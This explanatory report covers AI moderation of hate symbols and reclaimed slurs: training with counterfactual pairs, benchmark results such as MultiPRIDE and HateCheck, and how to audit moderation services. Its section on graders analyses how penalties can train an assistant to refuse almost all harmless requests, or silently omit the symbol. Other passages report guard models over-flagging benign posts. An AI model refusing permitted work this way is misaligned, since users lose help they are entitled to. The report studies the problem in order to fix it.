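Guard models trained on one fixed policy adapt poorly to another. Replacing Llama Guard 4's own policy with Bluesky's raised its score on the random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general model it was built from scored 0.44.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and a sense of what the community values. That seems right for disputed words. A prompt can state that gay men may joke with the f-word, but someone must first decide this, and people need a way to challenge the decision.

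### Training on pairs

A model can learn which details matter from pairs of training examples in which the symbol stays the same but a change in context flips the correct verdict. Researchers call such examples counterfactual. For instance, four posts might share one photograph of a plain black swastika painted on a wooden door, but differ in context enough that the correct verdict is not the same for all of them.

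| Caption | Correct verdict | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| "We painted this on our door for Diwali." | Allow | Remove every swastika |
| "I painted this on the synagogue door. Happy Diwali!" | Remove | Allow any post that mentions Diwali |
| "Someone painted this on our synagogue door. Did anyone see them?" | Allow | Remove any swastika mentioned with a synagogue |
| "We painted this on our own door. Hitler was right." | Remove | Allow any swastika on the user's own property |

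A model that uses only the picture must give all four posts the same verdict, so it gets two right. A model that reads the captions could still take a shortcut by removing any post that names Hitler. To rule this out, another set would need a caption such as "Hitler stole this symbol from us. Happy Diwali."

That surviving shortcut is a real danger. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) reports that classifiers trained with counterfactual examples did better on datasets they hadn't seen, and that a diverse mix of edits worked best for hate speech. But *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) found that this training also raised false positive rates on harmless posts containing identity terms. The rates rose most when the edits changed only the features that define hate speech or sexism,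 because the models learned to react to those features and ignore the surrounding context. A more diverse set of edits reduced the bias.

The training set therefore also needs pairs that differ in some detail but have the same verdict. HateCheck is a useful example. Wang and Song count 2,046 linked pairs in it, and the correct label changes in 600 and stays the same in 1,446. For the swastika, a pair with the same label might replace a painted symbol with a brass one, or a Hindu family with a Jain one. A developer who trains on HateCheck itself shouldn't then use it as a test.

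Pairs can help with images too. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes unsafe images paired with safe copies that change only the feature that made them unsafe. Vision-language models classified these pairs less accurately than ordinary test images, and adding the safe copies to the training data helped small guard models learn from fewer examples.

The guard model in *Shieldstral* (2026) was trained on a different kind of pair, where the content stays the same and the question changes. A violent post appears once with the question "Does this content promote violence?" and again with a question about a category it doesn't fit. This should help a model tell one kind of harm from another, but it can't teach the model that the same swastika is harmful on one door and harmless on another. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the model Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of random posts. The general model it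 was built from flagged about 10%, and human annotators considered 2.7% harmful. The researchers didn't test whether the training pairs caused the over-flagging.

### What MultiPRIDE found about the speaker

Whether a slur is being reclaimed often depends on who is writing, so an obvious approach is to tell the model about the author. MultiPRIDE, the competition on reclaimed LGBTQ slurs, tested this with author bios. It was part of EVALITA 2026, an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology, and attracted 19 teams. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) describes the data and results. Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed uses and for all other uses, so a system can't do well by ignoring the rarer class.

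| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed uses | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Always answering "not reclaimed" | about 0.45 | about 0.46 | about 0.48 |
| Organisers' baseline, text only | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Best system, text only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Organisers' baseline, text and bio | 0.90 | 0.70 | No bios |
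| Best system, text and bio | 0.90 | 0.74 | No bios |

Bios helped very little. More than half of the systems entered in both tracks did worse with them, and the largest improvement was about 0.03. Some teams blamed the bios' content, since many contain only a phrase like "Music lover" or the name of a city.

The high Italian scores are also weaker evidence of sensitivity to context than they seem. Three respelled forms of one Italian slur appeared only in reclaimed uses, while "trans" was non-reclaimed in 451 of 456 cases. A system could therefore classify many cases correctly by learning which words were usually reclaimed. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, came second in Italian with a simple model that counted words and word fragments and had no representation of who was speaking to whom.

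English had fewer reclaimed examples and much less agreement between annotators, and the results were poor. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* describes one of the better English entries, which had a macro F1 of 0.62. The system found only 32% of the reclaimed uses, and 70% of the posts it labeled as reclaimed were not.

Tedeschini and Fasulo, who entered as AIWizards, combined a model trained on a language model's guesses about whether authors were LGBTQ with one trained to detect reclamation. Each turned the tweet and bio into a list of numbers, *u* for the user and *t* for the text. A gate, *g*, then mixed the lists, number by number:

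combined = *g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × *u*

The system learned a value of *g* between 0 and 1 for each post, so it could rely more on the user when the text was unclear. In the team's own tests, it scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while an ordinary model given the same tweets and bios scored 0.90 and 0.67. The differences were small enough to be chance. On the official Italian test, the system scored 0.86, below the organisers' baseline of 0.90.

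Guessing users' sexual orientation brought no measurable benefit here, perhaps because membership of a group is only loosely related to reclamation. The language model labelled about 40% of the Italian posts as coming from people affiliated with the LGBTQ community, but only 19% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Many of the others presumably discussed LGBTQ rights.

The surrounding conversation may provide more useful context. Crescenzi and colleagues examined 20 of their text-only system's errors. Five involved people who quoted slurs to criticise or parody them, and four couldn't be understood without the rest of the conversation, which MultiPRIDE didn't supply.

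### Looking up what a symbol means

No model has learned every code, and new ones appear after its training ends. With retrieval, a platform stores meanings outside the model and adds the relevant entry to the prompt. An entry for the OK gesture would give its white-power meaning, date that use from 2017 and cite ADL as a source. It would also list the gesture's other meanings, such as approval and the diver's signal, with examples of each. The date lets a judge disregard the hateful meaning in a photograph from 2010. The source lets someone check the entry later, and such a check might have caught the listing of "tugeges" sooner.

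A store of example posts can make a judge worse if it lacks innocent uses. Crescenzi and colleagues added the three most similar posts from a collection built to detect homophobia and transphobia. Their system's score fell from 0.896 to 0.831, and the share of reclaimed uses it recognised fell from 81% to 70%. For a post that defended trans people as human beings, the search tended to find attacks on trans people that used the same words.

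The Bluesky experiment had a similar result. Instead of typical violations, Majumdar and colleagues gave models the ten past violations in each category that most resembled the post under review. The models flagged more posts and did much worse. The number of examples hadn't changed, so the resemblance was probably the problem. A sarcastic joke will resemble some past insult, and the models didn't receive an equally similar harmless joke. A store of examples should therefore return the nearest innocent use along with the nearest hateful one.

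Both experiments retrieved posts, not explanations of symbols. Avahi, a MultiPRIDE team, came closer to retrieving explanations. It looked up slurs in a database of reclaimed terms in Spanish and English and gave the results to Claude Haiku 4.5. Avahi had the best English score (0.64), was roughly level with the baseline in Spanish, and fell well below it in Italian (0.79 against 0.87), which its database didn't cover. These scores can't separate the effect of the database from that of the model, but they fit the *CuRSE-Bench* test in which a guide to the wrong region was worse than no guide.

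### Training on the spread of labels

Five people labelled each post in MultiPRIDE, and the organisers kept the majority view. A post that split the annotators three to two therefore counted the same as one on which all five agreed. A developer can train on the split instead. If *q* is the share of annotators who call a post reclaimed and *p* is the probability the model gives, training minimises

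−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If annotators split three to two, the model learns to answer 0.6, whereas training on the majority label would push it towards 1. A platform can then send posts that score near 0.5 to specialists.

Five labels are a rough measure, though. If 80% of all possible annotators would call a post reclaimed, five chosen at random will still split three to two in favour about one time in five. A score of 0.6 is a prediction that 60% of annotators would call the use reclaimed, not a 60% chance that the author meant it that way. Separate labels for what a post means and whether it should stay up would make the score easier to interpret.

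The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to mark doubtful cases without asking more people. Doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a model more permissive about borderline items. The developers used this effect to build stricter and more lenient models, and introduced a "controversial" label for items near the boundary. This helps find cases where the verdict depends on the mix of training data. But it measures disagreement between models, and two models could both confidently flag a greeting that Black readers disagree about.

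The same result points to a risk with training data in general. Whoever chooses the ratio of safe to unsafe examples also chooses how to trade wrongful removals against missing harmful content, perhaps without realising it.

### Written principles for assistants

General assistants can't have a separate policy for every symbol, so developers also train them on broader principles. OpenAI teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about what is safe, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) mostly explains why Claude models should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

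Explaining why a symbol is harmful could help a model with symbols that nobody thought to list. A model that has learned only to avoid swastikas will refuse to design a Diwali card with a swastika on it. If it has learned that Nazi displays are wrong because they threaten people, it has reason to help with the card and to be careful with a less familiar Nazi emblem.

Evidence on whether principles carry over to unfamiliar cases is mixed, and none of it concerns hate symbols. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people about ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training on cases resembling the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes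 poorly". A model trained on paired swastika cases could likewise learn to judge swastikas without learning anything about the Kolovrat.

### How a grader teaches refusal

Assistants also learn from graders, models that score their answers during training. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for doing what a user asks and 0 for refusing, and loses *k* points whenever the grader flags the answer. If the grader flags a share *f* of harmless answers that contain a swastika, helping with a harmless request earns 1 − *kf* on average. If it flags a share *c* of hateful ones, helping with a hateful request earns 1 − *kc*. The assistant learns the right behaviour only if the first figure is positive and the second is negative, which means that

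1/*c* < *k* < 1/*f*

A grader that penalises every appearance of the symbol has *c* and *f* both equal to 1, so no penalty satisfies the condition. If the penalty is small, the assistant helps everyone, including the person who wants a Nazi poster, and if it is large, the assistant refuses everyone, including the history teacher. The assistant may also learn to leave the symbol out and produce a Diwali card with only lamps.

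Even a better grader can teach an assistant to refuse harmless requests if the penalty for flagged answers is too high. Suppose an answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and the grader flags 80% of hateful answers and 30% of harmless ones. With a penalty between 1.25 and about 3.3 points, hateful answers score lower than refusals on average, and harmless answers score higher. With a penalty of 4 points, harmless answers average −0.2, so refusing scores higher. If the assistant can't predict which harmless answers the grader will flag, it learns to refuse nearly all harmless requests, even though the grader flags only 30% of harmless answers.

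The developer may not notice, because the assistant refuses every hateful request and so does very well on a safety test that contains no harmless requests. Lowering the penalty would fix this example, but for rarer symbols the grader may barely distinguish hateful uses from harmless ones. In that case, the grader needs paired training data and written exceptions before it scores other models' answers.

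## How can sensitivity to context be audited?

Two judges can be about equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services on public collections of hateful and harmless texts. On one collection, Perspective classified 62% of the texts correctly and Google's Natural Language service 63%. But Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, while Google's service missed 36% and wrongly flagged 39%. A forum that compared only their accuracy would not foresee that switching from Perspective to Google's service would remove far more harmless posts.

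A model can also score high while failing completely on a rare kind of post. Wang and Song's four models scored above 95% on HateCheck, a public test in which only 81 of the 3,728 cases contain reclaimed slurs. A model that got all 81 wrong and everything else right would have a balanced accuracy of 96.5%, just below the 96.6% of the best of the four. None of the four did that badly on reclaimed slurs, but nobody could have known that from balanced accuracy alone.

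### Building a test for one symbol

To test how well a platform's judge handles the OK gesture, for example, auditors should first write down the platform's rule, which might forbid posts that express support for white supremacy and allow other uses of the gesture. If they reuse the test for a platform with a different rule, or in a country with a different law, they have to recheck every label.

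The auditors then write items that share a symbol but differ in context. These four could all accompany the same photograph of a man making the gesture.

| Caption | Correct verdict | What the item tests |
|---|---|---|
| "White power." | Remove | Recognising the hateful use |
| "Passed my driving test!" | Leave up | Recognising an ordinary use |
| "My son's teacher says this means 'white power'. Is that true?" | Leave up | Telling a mention from a use |
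| "You know what this means." | Uncertain, so escalate | Noticing that the evidence is missing |

Pairing the hateful caption with each of the two harmless ones gives two tests. A judge that only searched for the words "white power" would pass the one with the driving-test caption and fail the one with the teacher caption.

Auditors should include the ambiguous caption because real posts are often ambiguous, but score it separately. They should also count escalating a clear item as a failure. Otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by escalating everything.

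People who know the symbol should check the test items before anyone runs the test. For a test about swastikas, that means Hindus, Buddhists and Jains as well as Jews. They can notice a caption that no real person would write, or a use labelled innocent that isn't. Labels in established datasets contain such mistakes, which accounted for some of the error that Hartmann's team measured in its audit. Two of the team reread a sample of the services' apparent errors and judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms to be hateful, and between 7% and 12% of each service's supposed misses to be harmless.

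If the checkers disagree about an item, the auditors should keep it and report the split. Test builders usually discard such items to get clean labels, which makes the test easier than the judge's real work.

### A score for pairs

A simple measure for paired tests is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right. The table applies it to 100 pairs, each with one hateful and one harmless item.

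| Judge | Hateful items right | Harmless items right | Average accuracy | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flags | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Never flags | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Looks only at the picture, flags half of them | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each item | about 50 | about 50 | about 50% | about 25% |
| Usually understands the caption | 90 | 90 | 90% | 80–90% |

A judge gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both the harmless and the hateful item correctly. A judge that always flags, never flags, or looks only at the symbol scores zero, because it gives both items in a pair the same answer. Guessing at random earns up to 25%, so a score near 25% is no evidence that the judge understands context.

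Wang and Song's results suggest that a pair score may be redundant, because it could have been predicted from the two separate accuracies. On the ready-made pairs they tested, the share with both verdicts right was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of those accuracies, as one would expect if the two errors in a pair were unrelated.

However, their models were so accurate that the pair score could not fall far below the product. If a judge correctly classifies a share *a* of the hateful items and a share *b* of the harmless ones, its pair score must be at least *a* + *b* − 1. With accuracies of 95% and 90%, the product is 85.5% and the lowest possible pair score is 85%. With two accuracies of 50%, the product is 25% and the pair score can be zero, as it is for the judge that looks only at the picture. The measure is therefore most useful where judges do badly, as many did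 with reclaimed slurs. Auditors should publish it beside the two error rates, since readers can't tell from a pair score of 60% whether the judge flags too much or too little.

An audit, like a training set, also needs pairs in which the verdict should stay the same. HateCheck has 421 sentence templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups, and a model should treat all seven versions alike. DeepSeek Flash missed hateful statements about women 4.4 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about the other groups.

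Comparing error rates across groups can mislead when the test sentences differ. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical sentences, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, and the true excess could be close to zero. Most of the raw gap arose because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. The model does mishandle those slurs, but that is a different fault from treating every mention of Black people as suspicious, and it needs a different fix.

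### HateCheck and its successors

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses functional testing, a software engineering method in which testers write a separate set of cases for each thing a program should be able to do. To choose what to test, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems punished people for quoting abuse to challenge it, so the test includes cases of such quotation.

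The finished set has 29 groups of cases, 18 hateful and 11 harmless. Most harmless cases differ from a hateful one by only a few words, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each case, and the team kept only those whose label at least four confirmed. It left out anything that depends on a conversation or a picture. It also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

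The team tested four systems: two research classifiers, Perspective, and a commercial filter called SiftNinja. All four did badly on reclaimed slurs, getting between 18.5% and 39.5% of the cases right. Comparing those results with the results for hateful slurs is more informative. One research classifier flagged 60.4% of the hateful slurs and 60.5% of the reclaimed ones, while Perspective flagged 66% and 72%. The two sets don't contain exactly the same slurs, so the comparison is rough, but neither system showed any sign of distinguishing reclaimed slurs from hateful ones.

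Perspective was right 28% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely by slur. It was wrong about all 19 cases with the in-group form of the n-word and all 32 with forms of the f-word, but right about 11 of 15 with the b-word. An audit should report results for each slur separately, because a platform for gay men and one for young women would have needed different advice about the same product.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports results for language models on the same test, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 was wrong about 71% of the reclaimed slurs but under 6% of the hateful ones. Mistral was wrong about under 24% of the reclaimed slurs but missed 39% of the hateful ones. Someone who looked only at reclaimed slurs would prefer Mistral, though much of its advantage probably came from flagging slurs less often.

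The later versions cover more languages but no longer test reclamation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 36,582 cases according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). It drops reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent of the English ones. Arabic is one of the ten languages, and Meta wrongly removed a post about reclaiming Arabic slurs while researchers were building the test. Test writers have to ask Arabic speakers which words they reclaim and write new cases, because translated cases can't reveal that error.

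*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted translations of 655 templates, native speakers corrected them, and local experts chose which groups to include. Three native speakers then checked each of 16,415 cases, and the team kept the 13,579 that passed every check, including unanimous agreement on the label. The team left out reclaimed slurs, which it considered absent from these languages. That may be true of established slurs, but if any group does reclaim one, a model could misjudge every reclaimed use and still get a perfect score.

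Ng and colleagues also used a language model to write 19,802 more colloquial cases, and people checked a sample of 400. This is an easy way to cover slang, but a model that hasn't learned a local reclaimed word is unlikely to write a test for it.

### Audits of services and models since 2025

Hartmann and colleagues audited five services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, by sending them about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives the results for two of the four datasets. HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit abuse, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implied stereotypes.

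| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implied: harmless flagged | Implied: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Most errors by OpenAI's service were false alarms on one dataset and misses on the other, so a platform couldn't tell whether it would be strict or lenient without knowing what its users write. Hartmann and colleagues found that, like older classifiers, the services relied heavily on group names such as "gay" and "Muslim", so they tended to miss hateful posts that named no group. On a third dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, only half of which were hateful.

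The audit is weaker evidence about reclaimed slurs, although Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services over-flag them. In the sample of false alarms they read, reclaimed language accounted for 10% of OpenAI's, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's and none of Google's or Perspective's. These shares aren't error rates, because they depend on how many reclaimed slurs the datasets contained and how many other mistakes each service made. Perspective's zero therefore doesn't mean that it handled reclaimed slurs well.

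Auditors can also give the same sentences to several systems to see how much a verdict depends on the choice of system. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) did this with seven systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, using more than 1.3 million sentences assembled from interchangeable parts, including 125 groups and 55 hateful phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

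Different scores don't always mean different verdicts, because each system has its own scale. Mistral's service seemed to flag anything above about 0.63, and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. But some gaps were too large to come from differences in scale. For praise such as "All [slur] are great people" with slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service returned scores between 0.02 and 0.14.

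Neither system was clearly wrong, because the right verdict depends on who is writing, and the systems had no information about the writer. Fasching and Lelkes also gave the systems no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to see which definition each one applied. The systems might disagree less if a platform supplied its rule and the conversation. Still, two platforms with identical published rules could treat the same post differently just because they bought different moderation systems.

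Systems can agree and still be wrong. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck cases that all four of their models got wrong, compared with about three expected if the errors were unrelated. In 24 of them, the models flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels as not hateful because it doesn't attack a protected group. The models apparently applied a broader definition of hate speech than the test did, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed these errors.

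Recent audits also give reasons to test a model's stated confidence, which a platform might use to decide which cases to escalate. MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors, so a platform that escalated only low-confidence cases would have sent few of those errors to a specialist. GLM's and DeepSeek's confidence was a much better guide to when they were wrong. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that the models they tested were overconfident and had trouble recognising irony. On a strict measure, and with the models playing political personas, the more safety-trained models were right 69% of the time and the less restricted ones 64%. Those conditions make the scores hard to compare with HateCheck's 95%, but the scores are still a reason not to assume that the 95% figure holds generally.

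### How many items are enough?

If auditors choose *n* items at random and find an error rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 items and an error rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 300 items and an error rate near 10%, it is about 3.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Comparing a judge's error rates between communities takes even more examples. If a judge wrongly flags 20 of 100 posts from one community and 30 of 100 from another, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. HateCheck has only 15 to 19 cases for each form of a reclaimed slur, which gives a margin of error of about 25 points for a judge that gets half of them right.

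Small samples can support a claim when the result is extreme. If something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n*. Perspective got all 19 cases with the n-word wrong, so its true accuracy on sentences like those was probably below 16%, which is low enough to conclude that it was failing.

A small sample limits what a company can claim about a small community. Suppose an audit of 1,000 posts with religious swastikas includes 30 from Jain users, and the judge wrongly flags none of the 30. The true error rate for Jain posts could still be 10%. The company can report that it found no errors in 30 posts, but it can't conclude that such errors are rare. It should sample Jain posts separately until it has a few hundred. If there aren't that many, it should publish the number it checked and add to it in later audits.

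These margins account only for chance variation in which items were sampled. They don't correct for a test with unusually hard items, or for items that are nearly copies of one another. The seven versions of a HateCheck sentence aren't independent evidence, so Wang and Song calculated their margins by template. Similarly, 100 pairs contain 200 items but count as 100 observations for the pair score.

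### Checks after deployment

A judge that passes a written test can still fail on real posts, so a platform should keep checking random samples of posts that contain a symbol such as the Odal rune, including both posts it removed and posts it left up. Appeals can't replace these checks, because they cover only decisions that somebody chose to contest.

| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the rune | 500 | 9,500 |
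| Posts that reviewers check | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes they find | 60 (30%) | 4 (2%) |
| Estimated mistakes in the month | 150 wrongful removals | 190 misses |

Nearly a third of the judge's removals were wrong, compared with one in fifty of its decisions to leave a post up. Even so, it probably made more misses than wrongful removals. By these estimates, it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the harmless posts and missed about 35% of the hateful ones.

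Four mistakes in 200 could mean anywhere from about 50 to 480 misses in the month, so the platform should check more of the posts it left up. Sampling from posts that contain the symbol already helps a great deal, because reviewers might look at thousands of randomly chosen posts without seeing a rune. Reviewers should assess each post without knowing what the AI judge decided, since people tend to defer to a machine's verdict.

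Auditors can check whether a judge is consistent by submitting each item several times, and can count a pair of items as correct only if both verdicts are right on every run. Consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since the models in Chance and Chang's audit were often wrong even though they gave nearly identical reasons from one run to the next.

The platform should rerun the whole test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Outside auditors have to repeat theirs on a schedule, because providers don't always announce changes. Hartmann and colleagues ran their main experiments in the spring of 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI didn't disclose enough about versions and updates for a customer to know how long such results would hold.

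The meanings of symbols also change, and a fixed test can't detect that. A test written in 2016 would have treated every OK gesture as harmless, and one based on Meta's slur list in 2024 would have marked a judge correct for removing "tugeges". Each test item should therefore record when someone last confirmed the symbol's meaning. Auditors should ask the community again after a new entry in a hate-symbol database, an election or a spike in successful appeals. Keeping some items unchanged lets them tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or the test.

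### What outsiders need to see

An outsider can't interpret an error rate without knowing the rule, the model version, the date, the number of items and how the auditors chose them. Along with these details, auditors should report both error rates for each symbol, community and language, with margins of error. Outsiders also need to be able to run their own tests. Hartmann and colleagues point out that fees and query limits keep many researchers and civil society groups from running large audits. European law gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, but they say this right didn't extend to Jigsaw's service, although Google owns Jigsaw.

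Approved researchers can search public posts on Facebook and Instagram through the Meta Content Library. The Oversight Board had asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of the library's users could do their research with it. Meta closed that recommendation in its March 2026 update without reporting such a survey. Meta describes the library as covering content circulating on its platforms, so it could help researchers find hatred that Meta missed, but it is unlikely to contain posts that Meta wrongly took down. Finding those would require a random sample of removed posts, which Meta could show to approved researchers under confidentiality rules and with names taken out.

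Publishing a test creates a real risk that developers will train on it, deliberately or by accident. Jigsaw reported near-perfect scores for Perspective on its own test data, and Hartmann and colleagues confirmed them on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published. In that dataset, a random hateful comment scored higher than a random harmless one about 97% of the time, compared with 70% to 83% on the other three datasets. Familiar data may explain part of the gap, though the comments in Civil Comments were also longer and more explicit.

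Auditors can publish their method and some example items while keeping the rest private. If a model gets 95% of the public pairs right but only 75% of equally hard private ones, it has probably learned the answers to the public ones. An independent body should hold the private items and replace some after each audit, because sending them to a company's service reveals them to the company.

Platforms also object that detailed results would help people evade the rules. Hartmann and colleagues answer that Perspective published more about its training data, thresholds and performance than its competitors did, which shows that a provider can be fairly open and stay in business. Openness may still have helped some people evade the rules. The risk depends on whether the published errors are wrongful removals or misses. Neo-Nazis gain nothing from learning that a judge wrongly removes 30% of religious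 swastikas, and Hindu users have a strong interest in knowing it. But learning that the judge misses nearly every use of a particular code could attract people to that code. The platform can publish wrongful removals for each symbol immediately, combine the misses for similar codes into one figure, and give independent auditors the full list while it fixes the gaps.
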